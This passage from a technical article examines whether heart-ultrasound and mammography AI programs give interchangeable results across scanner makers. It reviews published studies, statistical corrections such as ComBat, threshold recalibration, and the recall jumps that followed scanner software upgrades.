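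The number of patients with the disease in the smaller group usually limits a study. In one example from Watson and colleagues, a model that detects a gene mutation in lung cancer was tested on 1,465 patients. Only 6.1% of them, about 89 people, were in the smaller group, and about 22 of those would have had the mutation. The sample was large enough to show equivalence for specificity but not for sensitivity. An archive with thousands of scans from one maker and a few dozen from another has the same weakness.

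Ratios also make poor margins for this purpose. If sensitivity is 90% on one scanner and 75% on another, the ratio is 0.83, within the margin of 0.80 to 1.25. But the model misses 10% of cases on one scanner and 25% on the other, which is 2.5 times the proportion. Watson and colleagues chose these limits to allow comparison with other fairness research, and they stress that a real margin should be an ethical and clinical decision. A limit in percentage points, such as a difference in sensitivity of no more than 5 points, is easier to judge and gives the same result for cases found and cases missed.

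### What a handful of devices can support

Scanning more patients improves the estimates of the repeat error, the interaction and the average difference between the devices in the study, but it does very little to show how much other devices differ. Analysts with only two devices can measure the difference between them but, as Ye and colleagues note, can't estimate σ(device).

Six devices give only a very uncertain estimate of σ(device). Under the normal model, the 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate. If the estimate is 1.0 point, and the interaction and repeat error are the same as in the GE and Philips example, the RDC is 4.8 points, but it could be anywhere from 4.3 to 7.9 because of the uncertainty in σ(device) alone. With 20 devices, the interval for σ(device) would narrow to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate.

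Counting passes leads to a similar conclusion. If a program would fail on 39% of devices on the market, it would still pass on six randomly chosen devices about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Six passes out of six are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 39%. To show with the same confidence that the program would fail on fewer than 10% of devices, a developer would need 29 passes out of 29.

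Even these figures are optimistic because they assume the six devices are a random sample. In practice, developers test on machines they can borrow or that their partner hospitals own, and these are often recent, high-end models. Devices from one maker also share parts and software, so six models from two makers provide less information than six from six makers.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by making a narrower claim. If the claim covers only the six devices in the study, with their software versions, the developer doesn't have to estimate how other devices would behave, and the equivalence tests for the 15 pairs are enough to judge the average differences. Only a few companies make most heart ultrasound machines, so a study could include a current model from each.

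## Checking published claims of vendor independence for heart-ultrasound AI

To check a claim of vendor independence, a reader needs to know which makers' scanners took the test images and whether the program analyzed scans of the same patients from several machines. No comparison of the same patients across makers seems to have been published for any of the AI programs below, although the recordings already exist for at least one of them.

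### Us2.ai and the 2025 strain comparison

Us2.ai sells a program that measures GLS without human input. On its product page, *Accurate, Reproducible Strain Analysis*, the company says the program "works identically" on images from GE, Philips, Canon, Siemens, Fujifilm and Esaote, and labels it "6 Vendors Validated". It also says the 2025 head-to-head study tested the program on images from all six makers, with consistent results. The company in effect claims interchangeability, but it gives no margin.

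The study did not test whether Us2.ai is vendor-independent. Balinisteanu and colleagues scanned 62 people on all six makers' machines, for a total of 372 examinations, but Us2.ai analysed only the 62 from the GE machine. They state this in the methods and again among the limitations. If Us2.ai read every Canon recording 3 points too low, none of its results in the study would change.

The study does compare Us2.ai with other software. The table gives Us2.ai's average reading minus that of each current semi-automated package, in percentage points, with the limits of agreement in brackets.

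| Other package | Images it read | Endocardial | Mid-/full-wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE | GE | −0.3 (−4.2 to 3.5) | 0.7 (−3.1 to 4.5) |
| Caas Qardia | GE | −0.4 (−5.0 to 4.1) | Not available |
| Philips | Philips | −0.3 (−5.2 to 4.6) | 1.2 (−3.5 to 6.0) |
| Canon | Canon | −0.1 (−5.1 to 4.8) | 1.2 (−3.6 to 6.0) |
| Fujifilm | Fujifilm | 0.0 (−4.7 to 4.7) | 1.6 (−2.8 to 6.1) |

Us2.ai read GE recordings in every row, so the Canon row compares Us2.ai's reading of a GE recording with the Canon program's reading of a Canon recording. The row doesn't show how Us2.ai would read the Canon recording.

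For endocardial strain, Us2.ai's average was within 0.4 points of all five packages. This is a good result for a fully automated program, since a cardiologist could correct the other packages' tracking. Its mid-/full-wall readings were 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than the others. The product page gives a maximum bias between vendors of 0.6 points, but that figure covers only the semi-automated packages, not Us2.ai.

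Individual readings agreed less well. Us2.ai and GE's own program both analyzed scans from the GE machine, yet their mid-/full-wall readings of the same patient could easily differ by 3 or 4 points. The scanner can't have caused this difference, but the file format might have contributed, because Us2.ai used DICOM files and GE's program could use the original data.

Us2.ai's repeatability coefficient was 3.1 points for mid-/full-wall strain and 3.3 for endocardial strain, compared with 2.0 and 2.2 for GE's program. By these figures, the chemotherapy patient's 3-point fall would be real if GE's program had made both measurements, but could be measurement error if Us2.ai had. The comparison is a little unfair to Us2.ai because one very experienced cardiologist made all the semi-automated measurements. In a clinic where several people share this work, differences in how they outline the heart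 would make the semi-automated packages less repeatable but wouldn't affect Us2.ai.

### The missing test of Us2.ai

The study's recordings could show whether Us2.ai's results depend on the scanner. Balinisteanu and colleagues saved DICOM files at the full frame rate from all six machines, and Us2.ai needs only standard DICOM files, according to its *AI Echo, Plugged Into the Workflow You Already Run*. If the company or the researchers ran the program on the other 310 examinations, they would have readings of the same patients from every machine, including repeat scans. Sixty-two patients would probably be enough to test whether the average difference between machines is within 1 point.

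The researchers have said they will examine the effect of the images in future analyses. As of early December 2026, neither such an analysis nor a public reply from Us2.ai about the GE-only test seems to have appeared. The product page cites no other study that tested Us2.ai's strain measurements on several scanners.

This affects hospitals that buy the software now, for example through Canon Medical Systems USA, which sells it alongside its Aplio i-series scanners. The head-to-head study included one of these scanners, an Aplio i900, but Us2.ai did not analyse its images. The program may well perform equally on them, but the study did not test this.

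Other studies of automated strain often have a similar gap. *Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis for global longitudinal strain monitoring* tested an AI system on breast cancer patients, for whom a false fall in strain could affect treatment. All the images came from two models of GE scanner, and the reference values came from GE's EchoPAC. The researchers decided in advance that the system should reach an intraclass correlation of at least 0.7 with expert readings. But if true GLS had a standard deviation of 2 points among these patients, a program could meet that benchmark with limits of agreement of about ±3.6 points.

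The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* reports that one automated strain program was validated on independent groups of patients scanned with several vendors' machines, and notes that most strain studies haven't taken this step. Such validation supports a claim that the program is accurate on images from several vendors, but doesn't show that its measurements are interchangeable between them.

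Repeatability claims can also be misleading. Ultromics, which promotes its heart AI as vendor-neutral, claims "zero variability reporting". This claim may be true when the program analyses the same file twice, but it doesn't cover repeat scans.

### A 3D model meets a second maker's images

*Multi-vendor validation of automated left ventricular analysis from 3D echocardiography* (Zhao, Moon and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an AI model on images from a vendor whose machines had produced none of its training data. The model outlines the left ventricle in three-dimensional ultrasound scans and calculates its volume, muscle mass and ejection fraction. The test images came from 65 marathon runners at a different centre, who also had MRI scans for reference. The abstract doesn't name the vendor of the training images or the test images.

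The model's volumes and muscle mass agreed well with MRI, but its ejection fractions agreed poorly. Small volume errors in opposite directions can cause this. If a ventricle holds 160 ml when full and 64 ml after contracting, its ejection fraction is 60%. A program that measures 152 ml and 70 ml is off by only 5% and 9%, but it would calculate an ejection fraction of 54%.

Studying marathon runners may have made agreement on ejection fraction look worse. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which a given error lowers more when the people measured are similar, and marathon runners probably differ much less in ejection fraction than in heart size.

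Zhao and colleagues then trained the model further on nine images from the second centre. Agreement on ejection fraction improved greatly, with a smaller bias and narrower limits of agreement, so the original problem wasn't only a side effect of the statistic. But the model could have adapted to the new scanner, the hearts of endurance athletes or the new centre's way of scanning. Image quality also differed, averaging 2.5 out of 5 in the runners and 3.4 in the original data.

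To find out whether the scanner was responsible, the researchers could scan some runners on both makers' machines and run the original model on both sets of images. If it were equally wrong on both, the change of maker would not be the main problem. For now, the study supports a claim of accurate volumes on one other maker's images. Zhao and colleagues are suitably cautious, and say that better training methods might make "truly vendor-agnostic" analysis possible.

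### Many hospitals, but no results by maker

PanEcho and EchoPrime are research models that interpret entire heart-ultrasound examinations. Their developers tested them at several hospitals. A buyer could easily read the results as proof of vendor independence, though the developers don't present them that way.

*PanEcho* (Holste, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on about a million videos from Yale's hospitals and clinics. The model's average error in ejection fraction was 4.2 percentage points in later Yale patients and 4.5 at a heart centre in Budapest. The journal version, *Complete AI-Enabled Echocardiography Interpretation With Multitask Deep Learning* (2025), describes accuracy as high "across geography and time". The main text of the 2024 version gives no results by scanner maker.

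Even an outsider with access to the images would struggle to work these out for some test data. Two of PanEcho's test collections are public, but Elyasi and colleagues found that the images in one of them, EchoNet-Dynamic, lack reliable labels for the ultrasound machine's maker.

PanEcho's developers also tested it on bedside scans by emergency department staff. These scans include fewer views, so to measure the effect of that difference, the developers first gave the model only five standard views from ordinary Yale examinations. The AUC for detecting a clearly weakened left ventricle was 0.98 on these and 0.93 on the real emergency scans. For severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, it was 0.96 and 0.86. The number of views therefore explains little of the drop, but the operators, the patients and probably the machines all differed too, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

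Each emergency patient in this analysis also had a full heart examination within a day, which the researchers used as the reference. They could have run PanEcho on both examinations to see how often its answer changed for the same patient, although the operators would still differ.

*Comprehensive echocardiogram evaluation with view primed vision language AI*, by Vukadinovic, Chiu and colleagues, describes EchoPrime, a model trained on about 12 million videos from one centre, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Its average error in ejection fraction was 4.8 points at Cedars-Sinai and, at four other health systems, 4.1 at Stanford, 4.5 at Kaiser Permanente, 6.2 at Beth Israel Deaconess and 6.5 at Chang Gung in Taiwan. The main text reports results by hospital but not by scanner maker.

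Scanners might explain some of these differences, but so might other differences between the hospitals. Examinations from Chang Gung averaged 21 videos, compared with 31 to 51 at the three American sites outside Cedars-Sinai. The researchers also took the correct answers from cardiologists' reports, using search phrases specific to each hospital. Different definitions of "enlarged" could explain part of the fall in AUC for an enlarged left atrium, from 0.91 at Cedars-Sinai to between 0.65 and 0.77 elsewhere.

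EchoPrime's developers have data that could help isolate the scanner's effect. They compared EchoPrime with cardiologists on 4,607 pairs of examinations in which a cardiologist saw no significant change in the patient between the first and the second. They could sort these pairs by scanner to check whether EchoPrime's answers changed more often when the two scans came from different makers. They would need the scanner details from the original DICOM files, because they converted the recordings to ordinary video files before training and testing.

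Randazzo, Slivnick and colleagues ran a similar test on an amyloidosis detector from Us2.ai in *Independent External Validation of Deep Learning-based Echocardiographic Detection of Cardiac Amyloidosis*. The detector was trained at two sites and tested at ten, with an AUC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 93%. This is good evidence that it doesn't rely mainly on some quirk of the two training sites. It also gave a result for 91% of patients with one type of the disease, compared with 47% for a standard score based on several heart measurements.

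Randazzo and colleagues give results by type of amyloidosis but not by scanner maker. The detector was usable in 89% of patients overall, but it could still have failed often on one maker's scanners.

A small shift in scores could also change a patient's result, because the detector reports amyloidosis at a score of 0.8 or more, no amyloidosis at 0.45 or less, and an indeterminate result in between. The ten-site test can't show how often this happens because it didn't compare the same patients on different scanners.

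Us2.ai makes a more explicit claim for another product in *AI detects pulmonary hypertension from a single echo clip*. The company says the patient groups in its validation differed in geography, vendor and method of acquisition, and concludes that the model is robust enough for real-world use. Good accuracy in every group would be encouraging, but if the country, the patients and the vendor change together, readers can't separate the scanner's effect from the others.

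Developers could at least report how many examinations came from each maker, as *EchoDino* does. Its data for ejection fraction include 3,053 studies labelled GE Vingmed, 716 Philips, 196 Toshiba and 33 Siemens. Readers can see from these counts that any result for Siemens would be uncertain. If a quarter of the 33 Siemens patients, about eight people, had a weak heart, missing one more of them would lower sensitivity by 12 or 13 percentage points.

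### Test collections chosen to represent new devices

Qin and colleagues did more than most developers to plan for new equipment. They built SonoBase, a program that outlines organs in ultrasound images, and kept seven image collections out of its training. They chose each collection to "isolate" one kind of change, such as a new device, country or type of operator.

The image collections differed in several ways at once. For one collection, operators with one hour of training scanned pregnant women in Sierra Leone and Tanzania using handheld probes connected to smartphones. On these images, SonoBase scored 77.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outline when a user drew a box around the target. It scored 63.0 on images of the cervix from GE Voluson scanners in China. Because the two collections show different parts of the body, these scores don't show that the handheld probes suited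 the program better than the GE scanners. Qin and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the difficulty of the cervix images and the lack of similar training data.

The kidney collection comes closest to testing the effect of the scanner, but its score is an average over nine scanner models. None of the seven collections contains heart images.

SonoBase's heart results come from CAMUS, which contains only GE images, and SonoBase also trained on other images from that collection. Its average error in ejection fraction was 6.63%, within the range of disagreement between human experts. It put 13% of patients on the wrong side of the threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator, compared with 18% to 42% for rival programs. These results suggest that SonoBase works well on GE heart images like those it trained on, but they don't show whether it would work on images from a maker that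 wasn't in its training data.

### The evidence side by side

| Program | Training images | Test images | Same patients on several scanners? | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Us2.ai strain | Makers not stated on the product page | GE | Yes, but Us2.ai read only the GE scans | Close average agreement with other software on GE images |
| 3D model | One maker | One other maker | No | Accurate volumes on a second maker's images; better ejection fractions after more training |
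| PanEcho | Yale; no breakdown by maker | Yale, Budapest and Stanford; no results by maker | Not reported | Accuracy at several hospitals |
| EchoPrime | Cedars-Sinai; no breakdown by maker | Five health systems; no results by maker | Not reported | Accuracy at several hospitals, lower for some findings |
| Us2.ai amyloidosis | Two sites; no breakdown by maker | Ten sites; no results by maker | Not reported | Accuracy across many sites |
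| SonoBase, heart | Several makers, including GE images from CAMUS | GE images from CAMUS | No | Accuracy on familiar GE images |

The evidence supports the 3D model's accuracy on images from one maker that was new to it, but not on images from new makers in general. PanEcho, EchoPrime and the amyloidosis detector may be accurate on several makers' images, but their results are pooled across makers, so they can't confirm this. None of the six has evidence of interchangeability.

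### Questions for a developer

A buyer or reviewer can learn a lot from a developer's answers to these questions:

1. **What exactly do you mean by "vendor-independent"?** If the answer is that one patient gets the same result on different machines, the developer should name the machines and the margin.
2. **Which makers' scanners took the test images, and how many patients were there for each?** A list of hospitals doesn't answer this.
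3. **Did your program read scans of the same patients from different makers' machines?** It isn't enough that a study included several machines, as the Us2.ai case shows.
4. **How much did individual results differ between machines, and between repeat scans on one machine?** An average difference or a correlation can hide large disagreements.
5. **How often did the program fail or give an indeterminate result on each maker's images?** An overall success rate may come mostly from the most common scanner.
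6. **Where did the reference values come from?** If they all came from one maker's software, good agreement may mean only that the program has copied that software.
7. **What else changed when the scanner changed?** Different patients, operators or image quality could create a scanner effect or hide one.
8. **Did you test the version that you are selling?** The head-to-head study used version V1 (4.4) of Us2.ai, so a hospital that buys a later version should ask for newer results.
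9. **May we test it on our own scanners before we buy?** A hospital with two makers' machines could scan about 35 people twice on each, which would usually be enough to test a margin of 1 point for the average difference in GLS if the results vary about as much as GE's and Philips's did.

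## Correcting scanner effects and rechecking after software updates

A hospital that finds a difference between two scanners can reduce it in several ways. Some change only the cut-off that doctors apply, while others require a new model. The table lists them from the smallest change to the largest.

| Remedy | What it assumes | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each device | The measure ranks patients well on every device | Whether a patient keeps the same result after a switch |
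| A conversion equation | One equation fits every patient | Agreement in individual patients |
| One analysis package for all images | The images hold the same information | Scanner effects, and accuracy |
| Statistical harmonisation | Patients are alike on every scanner, or the analysis allows for how they differ | Agreement in individual patients, and any new device |
| Standardised preprocessing | The scanners differ only in things like framing and brightness | Accuracy and agreement on each device |
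| Training on many makers' images | Future images will resemble the training images | Interchangeability, and makers left out of training |
| Training that penalises scanner information | The model can measure the patient without any clue to the scanner | Accuracy on each device, and interchangeability |
| An outline retrained for each device | The outline holds everything the measurement needs | Agreement of the final number |

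### Thresholds and conversion equations

Setting a separate threshold for each device changes which scores count as abnormal without changing the scores themselves. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tried this with a commercial AI program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 0 to 100. They used 22,673 mammograms from three makers' machines in a Swiss screening programme. The threshold that best balanced missed cancers against false alarms was 23 for all the machines together, but 37 for the Siemens machine, 30 for the GE and 16 for the Philips.

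With separate thresholds, the program flagged 12.7% of the mammograms instead of 18.6%, and it detected 111 of 130 cancers instead of 109. On the Philips machine, it still detected only 27 of 35 cancers, while radiologists had detected 33. That comparison favours the radiologists, because most of the recorded cancers were ones they had found. Even so, a new threshold can't much improve a program that ranks patients poorly on one device, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may have to be used without AI. They also chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, so the thresholds may work slightly less well for other women.

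Separate thresholds don't help a doctor follow a patient over time, because any bias between the machines still looks like a change in the patient.

A conversion equation changes the number itself. In this invented example, a sonographer has scanned four patients so many times on each machine that repeat error has averaged out:

| Patient | GLS on A | GLS on B | B converted (B + 2) | Remaining difference from A |
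|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 18% | 20% | −2 |
| 2 | 18% | 18% | 20% | +2 |
| 3 | 20% | 16% | 18% | −2 |
| 4 | 16% | 16% | 18% | +2 |

B reads 2 points lower on average, and the best-fitting line for converting its readings is B + 2. The conversion removes the bias, but every patient's converted reading is still 2 points off. Patient 3's strain would appear to fall by a tenth if she changed machines. A more elaborate equation wouldn't help, because patients 1 and 2 have the same reading on B but different readings on A. This is the patient-by-device interaction, and no formula that uses only B's reading can remove it.

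A correction equation can also fail in patients outside the range used to derive it. In the West China liver study, subtracting a constant from the Mindray readings would bring them closer to the Aixplorer's in soft livers but move them further away in very stiff ones.

*Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* describes separate AI models for each maker's mammograms, with a slope and intercept for converting each model's output to the scale of Volpara, an existing density measure. Converting the outputs is much safer than applying one risk threshold to the raw values. However, the paper also cites evidence that density values from unprocessed images may vary between makers, and the conversion would carry over any such difference.

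### One package, or a statistical correction

Analysing every image with one software package removes the differences between packages but not the differences between scanners. In the pig-heart experiment, using the same program for all three scanners brought their strain readings closer together but moved them all further from the true values. Using one package still has a practical advantage because a hospital can reanalyse a patient's old recordings whenever the package changes.

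Statistical harmonisation estimates each scanner's effect from a large set of readings and subtracts it. The best-known method is ComBat, which researchers first developed for genetic data and now use widely in brain MRI. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, set out its model, which in simplified notation is:

reading = α + βx + γ + δe

Here α is the overall average, x is a patient characteristic such as age, and β is the effect of that characteristic. The scanner adds a constant, γ, and stretches or shrinks the remaining variation, e, by a factor δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and reverses the scanner's part:

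corrected reading = (reading − α − βx − γ) / δ + α + βx

Suppose the expected GLS for a patient's age is 18%, and her scanner reads 2 points low (γ = −2) and exaggerates variation by 25% (δ = 1.25). If the scanner reads 13.5%, the corrected value is (13.5 − 18 + 2) / 1.25 + 18 = 16%.

ComBat usually corrects many measurements at once, such as those from dozens of brain regions, and pools them to make its estimates for small hospitals more stable. With a single measure such as GLS, it has nothing to pool. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* adds that ComBat is often a poor choice for correcting whole images, as opposed to measurements taken from them.

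Scanner correction fails most dangerously when different kinds of patients use different scanners. Suppose two scanners are both perfectly accurate. Scanner A is in a heart failure clinic, where 80% of patients have heart failure with a GLS of 12% and the rest are healthy with a GLS of 20%. Scanner B is in a check-up clinic with the same number of patients and the opposite mix. The average GLS is 13.6% on A and 18.4% on B. A correction that ignores diagnosis removes this gap as if it were a scanner effect, adding 2.4 points to every reading on A and subtracting 2.4 from every reading on B.

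| | True GLS | "Corrected" on A | "Corrected" on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 12% | 14.4% | 9.6% |
| Healthy | 20% | 22.4% | 17.6% |

The correction created a 4.8-point scanner effect where none existed. Across both clinics, the average difference between sick and healthy people shrinks from 8 points to 5.1. Healthy people scanned on scanner B now fall below 18%, the lower limit of the normal range.

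Adding the diagnosis to x would solve the problem here, because the model would then compare sick patients with sick patients. But doctors often order a scan because they don't yet know the diagnosis. *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026) also distinguishes corrections that adjust for patients' characteristics from simpler ones that don't.

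In *Robust-ComBat*, David and Jodoin (2026) found this failure in real brain scans. On one measure of a nerve tract, patients with traumatic brain injury averaged 1.31 standard deviations below healthy people. If half of a hospital's patients have such injuries, its average will be about 0.66 standard deviations low even on a perfect scanner. When ComBat corrected a site with this mix, it shifted the patients' values towards normal, and only the most extreme cases still stood out. Using a small neural network to remove likely patients before estimating the scanner effect worked better than standard rules for excluding outliers, in tests where up to 80% of people had a neurological disorder.

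Jodoin and colleagues describe two more weaknesses of ComBat. It assumes that characteristics such as age have the same effect on measurements from every scanner. If a scanner always reads 20% too high, it turns a true fall of 1 point per decade into 1.2 points, and ComBat doesn't correct that slope. Adding a new hospital also shifts the overall average, which changes the corrected values for patients at every other hospital. Jodoin and colleagues therefore recommend aligning each scanner to one fixed reference group. Scanning the same people on every device avoids the problem of different patient mixes.

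### Changing the images or the model

Standardised preprocessing makes images more alike before they reach the model. Elyasi and colleagues' cropping and resizing rescued one outlining network but made some other results slightly worse. Preprocessing can't restore detail that the scanner discarded, and it can remove signs of disease. For example, fatty livers look brighter than healthy ones, but if a program rescales every image to give the liver an average grey level of 120, a healthy liver at 100 and a fatty one at 140 will end up equally bright.

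A model trained on images from many makers can learn which differences don't matter, but the training set has to be balanced. The breast density researchers kept a separate model for each maker because the images looked so different and some makers supplied far more of them than others. Using images from many sites doesn't guarantee balance. According to an executive of its developer, the program that Blum and colleagues tested had learned from about 6 million images from more than 100 sites. Most came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and the program did worst on Philips images.

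Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, used a design that can measure the benefit of varied training data. They trained breast density models on Hologic images, on GE images, or on an equal mix of Hologic, GE and Siemens images, then tested each model on images from every manufacturer. Only the mixed model was trained on Siemens images, so a good score for it on those images would support training on the manufacturers that a hospital uses, but would provide little evidence about performance on a manufacturer missing from the mix.

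Developers can also penalise a model for retaining scanner information. While the main network learns to measure the patient, a second network tries to identify the scanner from the main network's internal features. The main network then minimises:

measurement error − λ × the second network's error

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding scanner information from the second network. This method has the same weakness as harmonisation. If most heart failure patients are scanned on scanner A, signs of heart failure help to identify the scanner, so the main network may learn to suppress them. The main network may also keep scanner information in a form that the second network misses but another network could find.

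If developers have scans of the same patients on two machines, they can instead penalise the difference between the two results, which directly targets interchangeability. They still need to include measurement error in the formula, because a model that gives every patient the same result would incur no penalty for differences between machines.

The last remedy splits the model into a part that draws an anatomical outline and a fixed part that calculates the biomarker from it. Only the first part has to be retrained for a new device, and people can check the outline by eye. Zhou and colleagues adapted their wrist-bone program to the TeleMED probe without any expert outlines of TeleMED images. This saved time, because each Philips video had taken more than 30 minutes to outline. They first trained the network on unlabelled TeleMED images, using tasks such as filling in hidden patches, and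 then trained it to outline bones using the labelled Philips images. On 318 TeleMED images, its Dice score was more than 6% better than the baseline method's.

Small errors in the outline can still cause larger errors in volume. A circle drawn 4% too wide has a Dice score of 0.96, but a sphere of that width would have 12% too much volume. The approach also doesn't work for measures that depend on texture or speckle, because the outline leaves those out.

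### The upgrade that tripled recalls

A correction can stop working after a software update. A clear example comes from a 2023 study in which researchers ran a commercial AI program, Mia, on stored mammograms from breast screening in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. Mia didn't influence the women's care, so the recalls below are ones it would have made. All the images came from five Hologic machines of the same model. Mia's developer, Kheiron, had trained it on images from Hologic and three other makers but hadn't evaluated it on that machine model.

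With its preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of women for more tests, compared with 5.4% for the first human reader. But Mia's area under the curve was 0.95 on the full set of images, so it ranked women well, and the main problem was the threshold.

Kheiron used a sample of local images to set a new threshold, but the recall rate then jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, each at a different date. According to the image files, each jump coincided with an upgrade to that machine's software. Mia itself hadn't changed, but its monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old machine software and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new. The staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrades caused the jumps, since a change in the women attending would be unlikely to coincide with the upgrade on each machine.

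The first reader's recall rate and accuracy stayed about the same, so the readers would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women, a large improvement but still more than twice the first reader's rate. It would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first reader.

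The second threshold was hard to set because few women with cancer had been scanned since the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply 35 extra cases. At this programme's rate, a clinic would have to screen about 4,300 women to find 35 cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, concludes that a screening programme buys a specific version of the software, calibrated for specific hardware, and that both change during the contract.

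### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

Newer work shows that the problem in the Scottish case affects more than one program. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms. When the threshold was set on GE images and applied to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Applying a threshold set on Philips images to GE images is more dangerous because it lowers the number of alarms. False positives fell by 39% to 78%, but cancer detection also fell by 13% to 33%.

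Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, monitored Google's program live by running it silently alongside human readers at 12 London sites, with thresholds based on images from about 2016. Their preset target was a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. After two weeks, the program's rate was 11.3% against the first reader's 3.8% at one service and 12.3% against 5.3% at the other, so they changed the thresholds. In the following weeks, the first service met the target, with 6.7% against 4.7%, but the second still missed it, with 10.0% against 4.7%.

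New equipment may have contributed to the shift. In the researchers' older data, the program recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one Hologic model and 10.9% of those scanned on its successor. But the mix of patients and the human readers' behaviour had changed too, and recall rates varied so much from week to week that a gradual drift would have been hard to see.

Settings vary even between machines of the same model. For *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the file headers of test-object images from 498 machines in the UK. They found up to seven software versions per model, and X-ray doses on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. The audit does not show how much AI scores vary as a result.

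AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* describes a US study of 28,278 mammograms. Higher X-ray exposure was associated with more false alarms from an AI model but not from radiologists, while stronger breast compression showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that radiologists noticing no change is not a reliable sign that the AI is unaffected.

Updating the AI program can also change individual patients' risk scores even when the totals stay almost the same. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the program Transpara on the same 117,709 examinations. The new version gave its highest risk score to 689 of 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642 with the old version. Among 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, the number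 with the highest score went from 90 to 89, as 23 women moved into the top category and 24 moved out.

The closest example in ultrasound is *The impact of updated imaging software*, in which Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied 385 patients with breast masses, each measured with a scanner's old and new shear wave software. In the first measurement, the average speed rose from 2.95 to 4.80 m/s. The researchers had trained several models to recognise cancer from the old software's readings. With the new readings, the area under the curve rose from 0.90 to 0.94 for one model and from 0.87 to 0.93 for another, but fell from 0.89 to 0.85 for a third. An upgrade that improves the measurement can therefore make a model trained on the old one less accurate. The two models that improved might also need new thresholds.

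### A procedure for rechecking

A hospital can't run a full study after every update, but it can prepare a smaller check:

1. Log the settings and software versions of the scanner and the AI program with every examination, and set up an automatic alert for any change. Mackenzie and colleagues found that makers store processing settings in different parts of the file, often as unexplained codes, so someone has to work out where to look for each model.
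2. Before an upgrade, ask the maker what it changes, and scan a group of people on the old software. This can't wait, because some upgrades are impossible to reverse. If the hospital has several machines, it should upgrade one first.
3. Afterwards, compare the distribution of results with the weeks before, separately for each machine. Machines that haven't had the upgrade show whether the patients have changed, and so do manual measurements from the same weeks.
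4. Rerun a stored set of images if the analysis program has changed, or scan people again if the scanner has changed. Compare the results patient by patient as well as in total.
5. Follow a rule written in advance. For GLS, the hospital might accept an update if the 90% interval for the average difference lies within 1 point either way. A constant shift outside that margin would call for a new threshold or conversion, within the rules on changing an approved product. If individual differences have become too wide, neither will help, and the hospital should stop comparing results across the update until the developer has retrained the model.

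Comparing the distribution of results before and after an upgrade takes little effort but can miss a modest shift. A jump in abnormal results from 10% to 30% would be obvious within a few hundred examinations, but a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 examinations before the upgrade and 3,800 after it for an 80% chance of detection. Scanning the same patients on both versions requires far fewer people. If GLS varies between patients with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, detecting a 1-point shift takes about 190 patients before the upgrade and a different 190 after it. Repeat scans would take about 35 patients, provided the differences between each patient's two measurements have a standard deviation of 2 points.

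### Why stored images can't reveal a change in the scanner

A stored image reflects the scanner's pulse, filters and settings at the time it was made, so an unchanged AI program will usually give it exactly the same score after a scanner upgrade, however different the new images are. If the Scottish researchers had checked Mia only by rerunning old mammograms, they would have found no change. Stored images can reveal a change in the AI program, as in the comparison of the two Transpara versions, because only the program differs between runs.

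Raw data are a partial exception, because a hospital that has kept the signals from before the display filters can apply new filters to old scans if the maker provides them separately. But refiltering can't reproduce the effect of a new pulse or a different X-ray dose. Mackenzie and colleagues identify the Scottish upgrade as Hologic version 1.10.0.412, although the original report describes it as a change from version 1.7 to 1.8. If they are right, the upgrade raised the dose for thinner breasts as well as offering new processing, and only new images could have shown the full effect.

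Scanning a phantom before and after an upgrade gives a useful early warning, but it can miss changes that matter in patients, because processing that adapts to the image may treat a phantom differently from real tissue. Breast screening programmes can't easily test for these changes in patients, since repeat mammograms would expose women to extra radiation. Ultrasound doesn't use ionising radiation, so a clinic with two identical machines can scan the same volunteers on both, upgrade one machine, and scan them on both again. If the gap between the machines grows from 0.2 to 1.5 points of GLS, the upgrade has probably shifted the readings by about 1.3 points.

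Clinics also need to account for updates in patients they are already following, such as the chemotherapy patient. After an update to the analysis program, the clinic can rerun her first recording on the new version. After a scanner update, her cardiologist should treat the next reading as if it came from a different machine until the clinic has checked the upgrade.

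## Standards, regulation and the evidence a claim should rest on

A hospital can recheck its own scanners, but it can't make a software company test a program on other makers' machines. Regulators, professional societies and journals have more influence over companies. None of them seems to have set a general pass mark for vendor independence, and much of what they publish is advice that companies don't have to follow.

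### How a QIBA profile works

The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA) came close to a standard method. Its volunteers wrote a profile for each measure it took on. QIBA describes a profile as a standard way to produce a biomarker with a claimed performance.

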